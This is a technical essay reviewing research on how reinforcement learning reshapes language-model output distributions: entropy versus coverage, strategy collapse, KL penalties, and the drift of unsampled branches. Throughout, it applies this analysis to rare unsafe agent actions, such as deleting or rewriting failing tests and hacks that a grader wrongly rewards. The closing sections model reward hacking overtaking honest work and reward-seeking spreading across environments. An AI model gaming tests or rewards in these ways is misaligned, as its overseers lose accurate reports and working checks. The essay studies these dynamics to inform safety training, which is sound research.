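A policy can have low entropy and still have good coverage. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 tokens, chooses among four methods with equal probability at one of them, and is certain of the other 999. Its output entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats, so its policy entropy is 0.0014 nats per token. The policy would look collapsed on an entropy curve, but 32 samples will almost certainly include all four methods. If the one uncertain token instead led to an unsafe tool call 1% of the time, and to an ordinary action otherwise, policy entropy would be even lower, at 0.00006 nats per token. There would still be a 92% chance of seeing the unsafe call at least once in 256 samples.

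A policy can also lose coverage without losing much entropy. Suppose it always uses one method, but at 300 of its 1,000 tokens it is equally likely to choose either of two interchangeable words. Policy entropy is then 0.21 nats, not far below the 0.25 nats at which Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training in the runs described earlier. The policy can produce about $10^{90}$ different texts that all make the same argument.

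Something similar happens in trained models. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per problem on five mathematics benchmarks and compared token entropy with answer entropy, which they computed from how often each distinct final answer appeared.

| Starting model and trained version | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
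| DeepSeek-1.5B to ProRL | 54.5 to 65.4 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to DAPO | 43.0 to 61.3 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B to AceReason | 69.2 to 75.2 | 0.37 to 0.23 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B to Skywork | 69.2 to 74.7 | 0.37 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.54 |

Token entropy rose in two cases and fell in two, while answer entropy fell in all four. Skywork has lower token entropy than AceReason but slightly higher answer entropy, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders.

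Lower answer entropy isn't necessarily a loss, though. These problems generally have one right answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers. Yu and colleagues point out that, more generally, the same change in entropy can come from removing errors or from losing correct methods. Removing errors can even raise entropy. If a policy gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and two correct answers 5% of the time each, its entropy is 0.39 nats. Removing the wrong answer leaves the correct ones at 50% each and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. This contradicts a theorem in *The Invisible Leash* that RLVR always lowers the entropy of the output distribution.

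### Evidence that training narrows coverage

Yue and colleagues compared publicly released GRPO-trained models with their starting models, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B, on six mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample per problem ($k=1$), but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Results on coding and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

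They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH500.

| Training step | Held-out pass@1 (%) | Held-out pass@256 (%) | MATH500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

By the end, the model had lost a net 5.2 points of held-out pass@256, or about 43 problems, while its pass@1 had nearly tripled. Most of the pass@1 gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the coverage loss came later. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six slightly beat the starting model on MATH500 at $k=256$, and three matched or slightly beat it on the held-out problems. So coverage loss is common but doesn't always happen, and long runs seem to make it worse.

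The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the starting 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Some of the successes at large $k$ could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

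To separate entropy from coverage, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. On one benchmark this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the starting model's. A higher temperature flattens the distribution over every token, including tokens that only affect wording, so it can restore average entropy without restoring the missing solution paths.

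Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied the same kind of training by comparing next-token probabilities before and after training, token by token, along the trained model's own outputs. For the *DAPO* model, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions. Where the change was large, the new most likely token was already among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time, and its original probability was below 1% in only about 5% of cases. This is close to pure sharpening, although they add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter for performance.

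*The Invisible Leash* used many more samples. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version trained with ProRL, a method designed for unusually long training runs. They drew 8,192 samples per problem for mathematics and 2,048 for other subjects, and counted the problems each model solved at least once.

| Benchmark | Both solved | Only the starting model | Only the trained model |
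|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 and MATH500 | 533 | 5 | 0 |
| Minerva | 173 | 22 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 600 | 26 | 3 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 79 | 13 | 3 |
| LiveBench (reasoning, code, language) | 159 | 28 | 10 |
| SciBench (science) | 616 | 35 | 10 |

Chance explains only part of this. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 tries will often solve it in one batch of samples and not in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 135 losses and 26 gains.

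Guessing is a more serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Models don't guess uniformly, and the starting model still missed 11 of the 60 AIME problems, but a model that gives more varied guesses is more likely to hit the right answer by chance. The losses on coding problems are harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass tests.

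These studies counted only correct answers, but their results suggest that training can push a rare unsafe branch out of coverage in the same way, without ever having penalised it.

### Training that extends coverage

ProRL had argued that the pessimistic results came from a narrow choice of tasks. As Wu and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier studies concentrated on mathematics, where the starting models may already have had too much training, and such runs can end early without entropy control. ProRL combines a higher upper clipping bound, selective sampling of prompts and a KL penalty whose reference model is replaced from time to time. It greatly improved pass@k at large $k$ on some puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection where the starting model struggled.

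Wu and colleagues confirmed part of this with the same trained model that had lost coverage in mathematics. On a graph-colouring task and a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, it came close to perfect pass@k, while the starting model struggled even with very many samples. On other puzzles, such as counting legs and working out family relationships, it lost solutions. So a single training run can increase coverage on one task and reduce it on another. Coverage seems to grow most where the starting model was weakest and had little coverage to lose.

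These gains are compatible with the finding that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible, because improvements at each step multiply over a whole solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the starting model gets each one right 30% of the time. Each step is already plausible, but the whole solution has a probability of about 6 in a million, so even 8,192 samples would miss it 95% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution appears in 35% of samples. An unsafe plan made up of individually ordinary actions could become common in the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

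The theorem in *The Invisible Leash* doesn't rule such gains out. It shows that training on a policy's own samples can't produce an answer whose starting probability is exactly zero, but the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore work with a practical threshold, such as one in ten thousand, which is difficult but possible to cross.

The results are best read as measurements of particular models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with 2025 recipes. They don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can do now. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would overtake the starting model, and suggested that agents interacting with an environment over many turns might find new solutions. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at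 every $k$ they tested.

### Strategy collapse

Later work has shifted attention from final answers to methods. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied runs in which accuracy rises for a while and then abruptly crashes. They saw this in both Qwen and Phi models and with five training recipes, two of which penalised moving away from a reference policy.

They define a strategy by how rollouts respond to training. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$. A small update on rollout $j$, with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A_j$, changes the log-probability of rollout $i$ by about

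$$\eta\, A_j\, U_i^{\top} U_j$$

Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if rewarding one also makes the other more likely and if updates on other rollouts affect both similarly. Huang and colleagues used correct solutions to MATH500 problems to check whether this definition matches what a person would call a method. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different ones.

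Their explanation of the crash combines two theorems. The first shows that, as long as accuracy holds up, GRPO and two related algorithms push nearly all the probability for a prompt onto a single strategy. The second shows that decent accuracy across varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training keeps reducing the number of usable strategies until there are too few to maintain accuracy. The first theorem assumes that the learning rate is tiny compared with the clipping ratio and that rollouts are long but not too long. The second assumes that different problems rarely share an answer. That assumption fails on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, so Huang and colleagues don't expect collapse onto one strategy to cause a crash there.

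The result is a strong claim about standard recipes, but it probably doesn't apply to every recipe. It holds with high probability rather than always, and ProRL was built to sustain long runs. Huang and colleagues also showed that changing the recipe helps. They gave the policy hints toward four different methods for each problem and added a balancing term that stopped any one method from growing faster than the others. With Qwen3-4B, this raised pass@128 over the baselines by 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025. The hints did little without the balancing term, so the gain depended on keeping all four methods in use during training.

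Narrowing may also have other causes. According to Huang and colleagues' survey of related work, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes it to interference between problems and to winner-take-all learning, and a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues links it to continued training on problems the model already solves. The explanation from Yuan and colleagues would fit the table above, where coverage fell mostly after the early gains in accuracy.

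### Many optimal policies and no way to choose

The reward is part of the explanation. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that when correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, every policy that is always correct has the same expected reward of 1. This holds whether the policy always gives the same correct answer, spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers, or is any mixture of the two. The objective therefore has infinitely many optimal policies and doesn't favour the varied ones.

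Training can reach different policies with the same reward, depending on the path it takes. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A a probability of 20%, correct answer B 10%, and a wrong answer 70%. If each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact policy gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. A and B have the same advantage, but A is twice as likely, so its logit at first rises twice as fast. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the odds of A against B have grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both answers earn the same reward. The natural policy gradient, which removes the probability factor, would have kept the odds at 2 to 1. Real training also estimates the gradient from small groups of rollouts, which can miss B altogether.

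A KL penalty does pick out one policy. With a starting model $a(y)$, a check $v(y)$ equal to 0 or 1, and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$p_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, this approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its incorrect answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Correct answers keep their original odds relative to one another, so in this ideal case training would lose no correct branch.

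Dymetman argues that collapse happens because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. The objective then ranks imperfect policies, and when $\beta$ is small, the ranking depends almost entirely on accuracy. With $\beta = 0.001$, a policy that is right one percentage point more often scores higher even if it is almost 10 nats further from the starting model. The easiest way to build a very accurate policy is to memorise a few answers.

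In a small example, the outputs are strings of three symbols from a set of three, and a string is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol when it chooses the last. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on a single string. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six correct strings that don't repeat one symbol throughout, which the trained policy rarely produces.

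The example is exact, but its policy is too limited to be both accurate and varied. The best match to the filtered model by one standard measure was correct only about 39% of the time. The example therefore proves less about modern language models, which can look back at the whole text. Still, Dymetman cites earlier proofs that standard language models can't match the filtered models produced by some simple checks, and describes the link from small $\beta$ to collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

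### How a KL penalty can favour one mode

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach a harsher conclusion from the same formula. They assume that training works perfectly and reaches the best policy, and then ask what that policy looks like. For any two outputs with rewards $R(y_1)$ and $R(y_2)$, the odds are

$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

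The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and one of two initially equally likely answers earns 0.01 more, perhaps from a small bonus for brevity, the best policy makes that answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the exponential equals 1, so an answer that starts out 99 times less likely than the other stays that way at every value of $\beta$. On this account, the penalty never evens out unequal starting odds, and a weak penalty leaves almost no probability on any answer that scores even slightly below the best.

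Dymetman blames a model that can't reach the target, while GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target itself. Under the second account, strictly binary rewards cause no new loss among correct answers, and the existing imbalance simply persists. That account therefore can't by itself explain why trained models lose answers that their starting models could find. It applies more strongly when rewards vary by degree, as with a reward model or bonuses for length and format. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself, under idealised learning dynamics. In that case, a KL penalty only works against the collapse and needs careful tuning.

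There is little experimental evidence that a weak penalty protects coverage. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed weight, the best policy concentrates on a single strategy if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next one is large enough.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The best policy does give every action a nonzero probability, but that doesn't guarantee coverage. At odds of 22,000 to 1, the disfavoured answer has about a 1% chance of appearing in 256 samples, so if it were an unsafe action, a test of that size would almost always miss it.

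## What a training step does to a branch that was not sampled

A branch that is no longer sampled earns no rewards or penalties, but its probability keeps changing. Each update makes some sampled rollouts more likely and others less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so if the sampled rollouts become more likely overall, the unsampled branches together become less likely by the same amount, and vice versa. The probability of an unsafe branch can therefore fall for many steps without any penalty, and later rise for reasons unrelated to safety.

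### The same factor for every unsampled branch

In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the possible outputs for a prompt as a fixed list of separate branches, some correct and some wrong. They say a policy over-sharpens if any correct branch loses probability.

The ideal case is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section with unlimited samples. All correct branches share an advantage $A_+ \ge 0$ and all wrong ones share $A_- \le 0$. The best policy multiplies the probability of each correct branch by $e^{A_+/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z$ is an average of $e^{A_+/\beta}$ and $e^{A_-/\beta}$, which is no larger, so $Z$ can't exceed $e^{A_+/\beta}$. Every correct branch therefore keeps or gains probability.

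A real group has only $G$ rollouts. If branch $o_i$ appears $N_i$ times among them, with advantage $A_i$, the policy that best fits the group is

$$\hat\pi(o_i) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right), \qquad Z' = \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(o_j)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_j A_j}{\beta G}\right)$$

An unsampled branch has $N_i = 0$, so its exponential equals 1 and its new probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)/Z'$. The factor $1/Z'$ is the same for every unsampled branch, whether it is correct or wrong, safe or unsafe.

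Suppose $G = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, and the group contains only two branches, one correct and one wrong. The unsampled branches have a total probability of 10%, and one of them is an unsafe branch with probability 0.0001.

| | Policy mostly right | Policy mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct branch, before | 0.7, drawn 6 times | 0.2, drawn twice |
| Wrong branch, before | 0.2, drawn twice | 0.7, drawn 6 times |
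| Advantage if correct | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Advantage if wrong | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| $Z'$ | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| Correct branch, after | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Wrong branch, after | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Unsafe branch, after | 0.000076 | 0.000116 |

In both cases the exponent is +0.433 for the correct branch and −0.433 for the wrong one. When the policy is mostly right, $Z' = 0.7e^{0.433} + 0.2e^{-0.433} + 0.1$, or about 1.31. When it is mostly wrong, the 0.7 and the 0.2 are swapped, and $Z'$ is about 0.86.

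The unsafe branch loses about a quarter of its probability in one case and gains about a sixth in the other, although nobody scored it in either. Its probability relative to any other unsampled branch doesn't change. If a harmless unsampled branch was ten times as likely as the unsafe one before the update, it still is afterwards. A fall of this kind is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about the unsafe branch.

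### When unsampled branches lose

Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound on $Z'$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards (1 for correct and 0 for wrong), it simplifies to

$$Z' \ge 1 + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\left(\pi^{+}_{\min} - \pi^{-}_{\max}\right)$$

where $\pi^{+}_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely correct branch in the group and $\pi^{-}_{\max}$ is that of the most likely wrong one. If the first exceeds the second, $Z'$ is above 1 and every unsampled branch loses probability. This typically happens when the policy already does well on the prompt.

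The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a correct branch at 0.40 and a wrong one at 0.42, each drawn four times, $Z'$ is still 1.09. As a rough rule, though, unsampled branches lose probability on prompts the policy mostly solves and gain it on prompts the policy mostly fails. If training goes well, the policy mostly solves more and more prompts, so unsampled branches lose probability on more of them.

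These numbers are targets for a whole batch, and the policy would reach them only if it kept training on the same group until it fitted that group completely. Fan and colleagues show that a single step moves the policy only part of the way. With a step size of 0.01, the first step in the mostly-right case lowers the unsafe branch's probability by about 0.2%, compared with the target reduction of 25%.

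The target also depends heavily on $\beta$, and $\beta = 1$ is very large. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the mostly-wrong case, $Z'$ is about 15 and the unsafe branch's target is 0.0000065, well below its starting value. The first step away from the starting model doesn't depend on $\beta$, so it still raises the unsafe branch slightly, away from the batch target.

Fan and colleagues' formula is exact for an objective that is linear in the probabilities and slightly different from the batch objective they write down. The batch objective has no maximum if any sampled rollout has a negative advantage, because it keeps increasing as that rollout's probability goes to zero.

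The equal rescaling has a simpler justification, though. Suppose each branch has its own logit and the policy takes one ordinary gradient step without a KL penalty. The change in a branch's logit is then proportional to

$$\frac{N_i A_i}{G} - \pi_i\,\overline{A}$$

where $\overline{A}$ is the group's average advantage. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so $\overline{A}$ is zero. The logit of an unsampled branch doesn't move at all, and its probability changes only because the others' logits do.

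Fan and colleagues studied correct answers to mathematics problems, so applying their result to unsafe branches is an extrapolation. It is a small one, because the factor $1/Z'$ doesn't depend on what the unsampled branch contains. The assumption that each branch has its own logit is much harder to defend than this extrapolation.

### Larger groups delay the loss

If finite groups cause the problem, larger groups should fix it. Fan and colleagues tested this on a small softmax classifier with four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian inputs for 500 steps. At each step they sampled $G$ labels and gave every Cat or Persian label a reward of 1, since both are correct for a Persian cat.

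The classifier always ended up giving only one of the two correct labels, and early sampling noise determined which one. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with normalised advantages. Momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, and the AdamW optimiser both sped up the collapse compared with plain gradient descent. With momentum, it took fewer than 20 steps at every group size.

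The formula suggests why more samples don't restore the even-handed ideal, in which every correct branch has the full exponent $A_+/\beta$. As $G$ grows, the fraction $N_i/G$ approaches the branch's probability. A correct branch with probability 0.0001 then has an exponent of only $0.0001 \times A_+/\beta$, so at moderate values of $\beta$ the training step treats it almost as if it were unsampled.

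In the previous section's example, which followed the exact policy gradient without sampling, the probability of correct answer B fell from 10% to about 6.6% by the time the policy was right 99% of the time. So the guarantee that no correct branch loses probability, which holds for the best policy under a KL penalty, doesn't hold during ordinary training.

More rollouts can even be worse than very few. Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often a group contains a learning signal but misses a particular rare correct branch. If one rollout is correct with probability $\mu$ and takes the rare branch with probability $\tau$, the chance is

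$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the probability that a group updates the policy without including the rare branch is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for 8, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Small groups often contain no signal, so they do little damage, and very large groups usually include the rare branch. Most systems use sizes in between, which are the most likely to update the policy without it.

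In one simulation, a policy had 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions grew at every group size (the number of samples per prompt). But at intermediate sizes it concentrated on a small subset, and most correct actions lost probability. Groups of 131,072 avoided this almost entirely, though nobody uses groups that large in practice. Real language models showed a similar pattern on AIME 2025, where groups of 8 gave a higher pass@1 than groups of 2 but a lower pass@256.

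*BroRL* (2025) argues for much larger groups. It splits the change in the total probability of correct answers into several terms, one of which comes from unsampled actions. That term can be negative, and it shrinks as the number of rollouts per prompt grows. In the paper's simulation, large groups eliminated drops in the total. This is compatible with the other results, because the total can rise while the probabilities of many individual correct branches fall.

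A shortcut that the reward program wrongly accepts counts as a correct branch in all of these calculations. Training with ordinary group sizes could therefore make a rare shortcut even less likely simply because no rollout happened to take it. Developers might then see fewer shortcuts and wrongly credit their safety training.

### How a direct penalty fades

Now suppose the reward program does catch the unsafe branch. In the simplest model, the policy chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and an unsafe one with reward −1. If the unsafe action has probability $p$, the average reward is $-p$, so the advantages are $-(1-p)$ for the unsafe action and $+p$ for the safe one. Under the exact policy gradient, each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage:

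$$\frac{dz_{\text{unsafe}}}{dt} = -p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz_{\text{safe}}}{dt} = p(1-p)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The unsafe logit therefore falls relative to the safe one at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, and the softmax turns this relative change into a change in probability by multiplying by $p(1-p)$ again. For small $p$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -2p^2, \qquad p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 + 2p_0 t}$$

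where $p_0$ is the starting probability. The unsafe action's probability eventually falls like $1/(2t)$ and never reaches zero. One factor of $p$ is there because a rare action seldom appears in the samples, and the other because a given change in logit moves a rare action's probability very little.

Halving a probability of 1% takes 50 units of $t$, halving 0.01% takes 5,000, and halving 0.0001% takes 500,000. Each hundredfold reduction takes a hundred times as long as the one before. Direct penalties are therefore effective against common bad behaviour but very weak against rare bad behaviour.

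GRPO's normalisation speeds this up without changing its form. If the safe action always succeeds, a lone unsafe rollout in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of

$$-\sqrt{G-1}$$

which is −2.65 for a group of 8 and −3.87 for a group of 16. For a rare action, this multiplies the rate of decline by $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the decline is still proportional to $p^2$. A group with no unsafe rollout gives no penalty.

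Making the penalty for unsafe rollouts harsher doesn't help much. No rollout in a group of $G$ can have a normalised advantage below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however low its reward. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight succeed, a reward of −100 for the unsafe one has the same effect as a reward of −1. A harsher penalty does make a difference when some of the others fail in ordinary ways, because it gives the unsafe rollout a lower advantage than those failures. With a pass-or-fail reward, they would all get the same advantage.

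In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours, where training changes only the weights of the mixture. They prove that under the exact gradient, the weight of every behaviour with less than the highest reward tends to zero as training time goes to infinity, although real training stops long before that limit.

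### How often a rare branch appears

*DAPO* uses 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts. If the policy can take an unsafe branch on every prompt, and does so with probability $10^{-4}$ per rollout, the branch appears about 0.8 times per step on average, and 44% of steps don't contain it. At $10^{-6}$, it appears about once in 122 steps, or about eight times in a run of 1,000 steps.

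An agent usually has fewer chances than this. If only one task in a hundred gives it access to a file it shouldn't delete, a branch it takes with probability $10^{-4}$ on those tasks appears about once in 122 steps. At $10^{-6}$ it appears about once in 12,000 steps, so in many runs it never appears.

A rare branch has a large effect on the gradient when it is sampled. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies training on rollouts that a policy produces with hints, but part of its analysis also covers ordinary sampling. A batch of $N$ samples misses an output of probability $q$ with probability $(1-q)^N$. When the output does appear, it contributes $1/(Nq)$ times as much to the gradient as it does on average. For a branch with probability $10^{-6}$ and a batch of 8,192 rollouts, one sample delivers about 122 steps' worth of penalty. The smooth $1/t$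 curve therefore averages over long stretches without a sample and occasional large penalties, and two runs with the same settings can penalize the same branch by quite different amounts.

For a branch this rare, the direct penalty is also much weaker than the indirect drift. In the mostly-right case above, rescaling lowers the unsafe branch's log-probability by about 0.22 times the learning rate at the first step. If the unsafe branch would get the same advantage as a wrong answer, −1.73, the expected direct penalty at a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by only about 0.0002 times the learning rate, roughly a thousandth as much. On a prompt where the policy mostly fails, the drift raises the unsafe branch's probability.

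If the probability of an unsafe branch falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005 during training, the penalty probably contributed little directly. The fall would mostly come from the policy becoming more confident in other branches. If later training makes the policy less confident in them, for example on a new set of harder tasks, the unsafe branch's probability should recover in proportion.

### How shared weights spread a penalty or a collapse

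These calculations give each branch its own logit, but every output of a language model depends on the same weights. By the formula from Huang and colleagues in the previous section, an update on one rollout also changes the probability of others, even ones outside the group. If the gradients of an unsampled rollout and a penalised one point in similar directions, the unsampled rollout's probability falls too.

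A penalty on one branch can also lower the probability of similar branches that were not sampled, which is the main reason to expect training to do more than the arithmetic suggests. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in one rollout and gets a penalty. If rewriting the test so that it always passes would produce a similar gradient, the penalty makes both actions less likely, even if the agent has never rewritten a test that way. It could also make the agent less likely to delete tests in codebases that weren't part of training. The unsampled unsafe branches then lose probability relative to other unsampled branches, so training has removed some of the unsafe behaviour itself.

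But under the same formula, shared weights can also reduce safety. Most of the text in an unsafe episode is ordinary, since the agent reads the same files and runs the same commands as in an acceptable one. Rewarding acceptable episodes could therefore make the unsafe episode more likely too. Penalties can also suppress behaviour that developers want to keep. In the agents described earlier, penalising failed episodes made successful ones less likely.

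Fan and colleagues used the same cat classifier to test how collapse spreads, an effect they call semantic coupling. They trained it only on Persian inputs and measured the probability that it correctly answered Siamese for a Siamese cat. That probability fell steadily, and it fell faster when the two inputs shared more features or when the groups were larger. Larger groups therefore delayed the collapse on the training input but did more damage to a similar input.

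The inputs are short lists of numbers, so the coupling is easy to calculate. In a linear classifier, the share of a logit change that carries over from Persian to Siamese inputs is the inner product of the two inputs divided by the Persian input's inner product with itself. This gives 72% for the most similar pair tested, 64% for the middle one and 58% for the least similar.

The experiment probably mixes two effects. Answering "Siamese" for a Persian cat earned a reward of 0, and centring the advantages on the group's mean turned that into a penalty. Part of the fall may come from this justified penalty spreading to an input where "Siamese" is the right answer. A safety penalty could spread too far in the same way. An agent that learns not to delete files in one setting might also stop deleting them in another where the user has asked it to.

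Fan and colleagues' theory for the result is less convincing than the result itself. They derive a ratio that measures how much more strongly an update pushes a sampled branch than an unsampled one on the related input. It grows with $\lambda/\rho$, the similarity of an output's gradient to itself divided by its similarity to others. The main text links greater overlap between the inputs to a higher $\lambda/\rho$, which would explain the faster collapse. But the appendix calculates the reverse, with 1.38 for the most similar pair and 1.72 for the least similar. The problem is probably that the ratio measures only the relative push on the two branches. How much of the update carries over to the related input cancels out of the ratio, and may matter more.

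Barzdukas and colleagues showed that training real language models can change their behaviour on prompts left out of the training. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to act as a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question with a label, A or B. Alice answered questions with label A correctly and refused those with label B, and Bob did the opposite. After this fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

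They then used reinforcement learning only on questions with label A and rewarded correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice nearly every time, although the reward didn't depend on the name. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 with label B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

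The same pattern appeared in models from the Qwen and Llama families and in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. It also appeared when the two characters differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. In a further experiment that used years as labels, training on 2025 tasks improved performance on those tasks but left the model performing poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027.

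These models had an artificial structure built into them, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The mechanism matters for unsafe branches because training selected a whole character, including what it did on prompts outside the training set. If an unsafe response to an unusual situation belongs to the same learned pattern as good behaviour on the training tasks, rewarding the good behaviour could strengthen the unsafe response even if it is never sampled. Training could also remove an unsafe response without sampling it, by suppressing the pattern it belongs to.

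*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to illustrate how small effects of this kind could add up. The model tracks reward-seeking, or reasoning about what the grader will reward, across many training environments. When training reinforces this reasoning in one environment, it also becomes more common in others, by a smaller amount that depends on how similar the environments are. These increases accumulate, so with more environments, reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting probability. This result assumes that reward-seeking helps performance on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The model also assumes that the transfers add together, and nobody has yet checked its equations against training data from real models.

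### When the rare branch pays better

In the cases so far, the unsafe branch was either penalised or not sampled, but it may also receive more reward than honest work. Geodesic Research, an organisation that tries to give models good tendencies that survive reinforcement learning, studied this case in 2026 with another toy model, which has three actions with separate logits. Geodesic compared training on the exact gradient with training on small groups of samples.

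When two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less, the good action that starts out more likely comes to dominate, as with correct answers A and B earlier. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for any number of equally good behaviours, showing that the odds in favour of the more likely one keep growing under the exact gradient. With small groups, the outcome also depends on luck. Runs that began with equal probabilities for the two good actions ended with very different ones, and the differences were larger with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Sampling one action early made it more likely to be sampled and reinforced again.

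This case covers any trait that the reward ignores. Geodesic also modelled a policy whose good and bad motives produced the same actions in training. Runs with different starting mixtures of motives had identical training curves, but only the run that began with mostly good motives behaved well in new situations.

In the unequal case, one action is an honest attempt, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the other is a hack that gets full reward every time. If the two start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest attempt first and can look safe for a long time. But with the exact gradient, it always switches to the hack eventually.

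A version of the earlier calculation shows how long this takes. Once the policy either works honestly or hacks, the average reward is 0.8 for honest work and 1 for the hack. If the hack has probability $p$, the exact gradient gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.4\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The equation has the same $p^2$ as before, now with a positive sign. Starting from 1%, the hack takes about 270 units of $t$ to reach 50%, and almost half of that time is spent getting from 1% to 2%. Starting from 0.01%, it takes about 25,000 units. For nearly all of this time, the hack is too rare to notice in the training data, and then its probability rises quickly. In this model, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability, but a lower starting probability doesn't change where training ends up.

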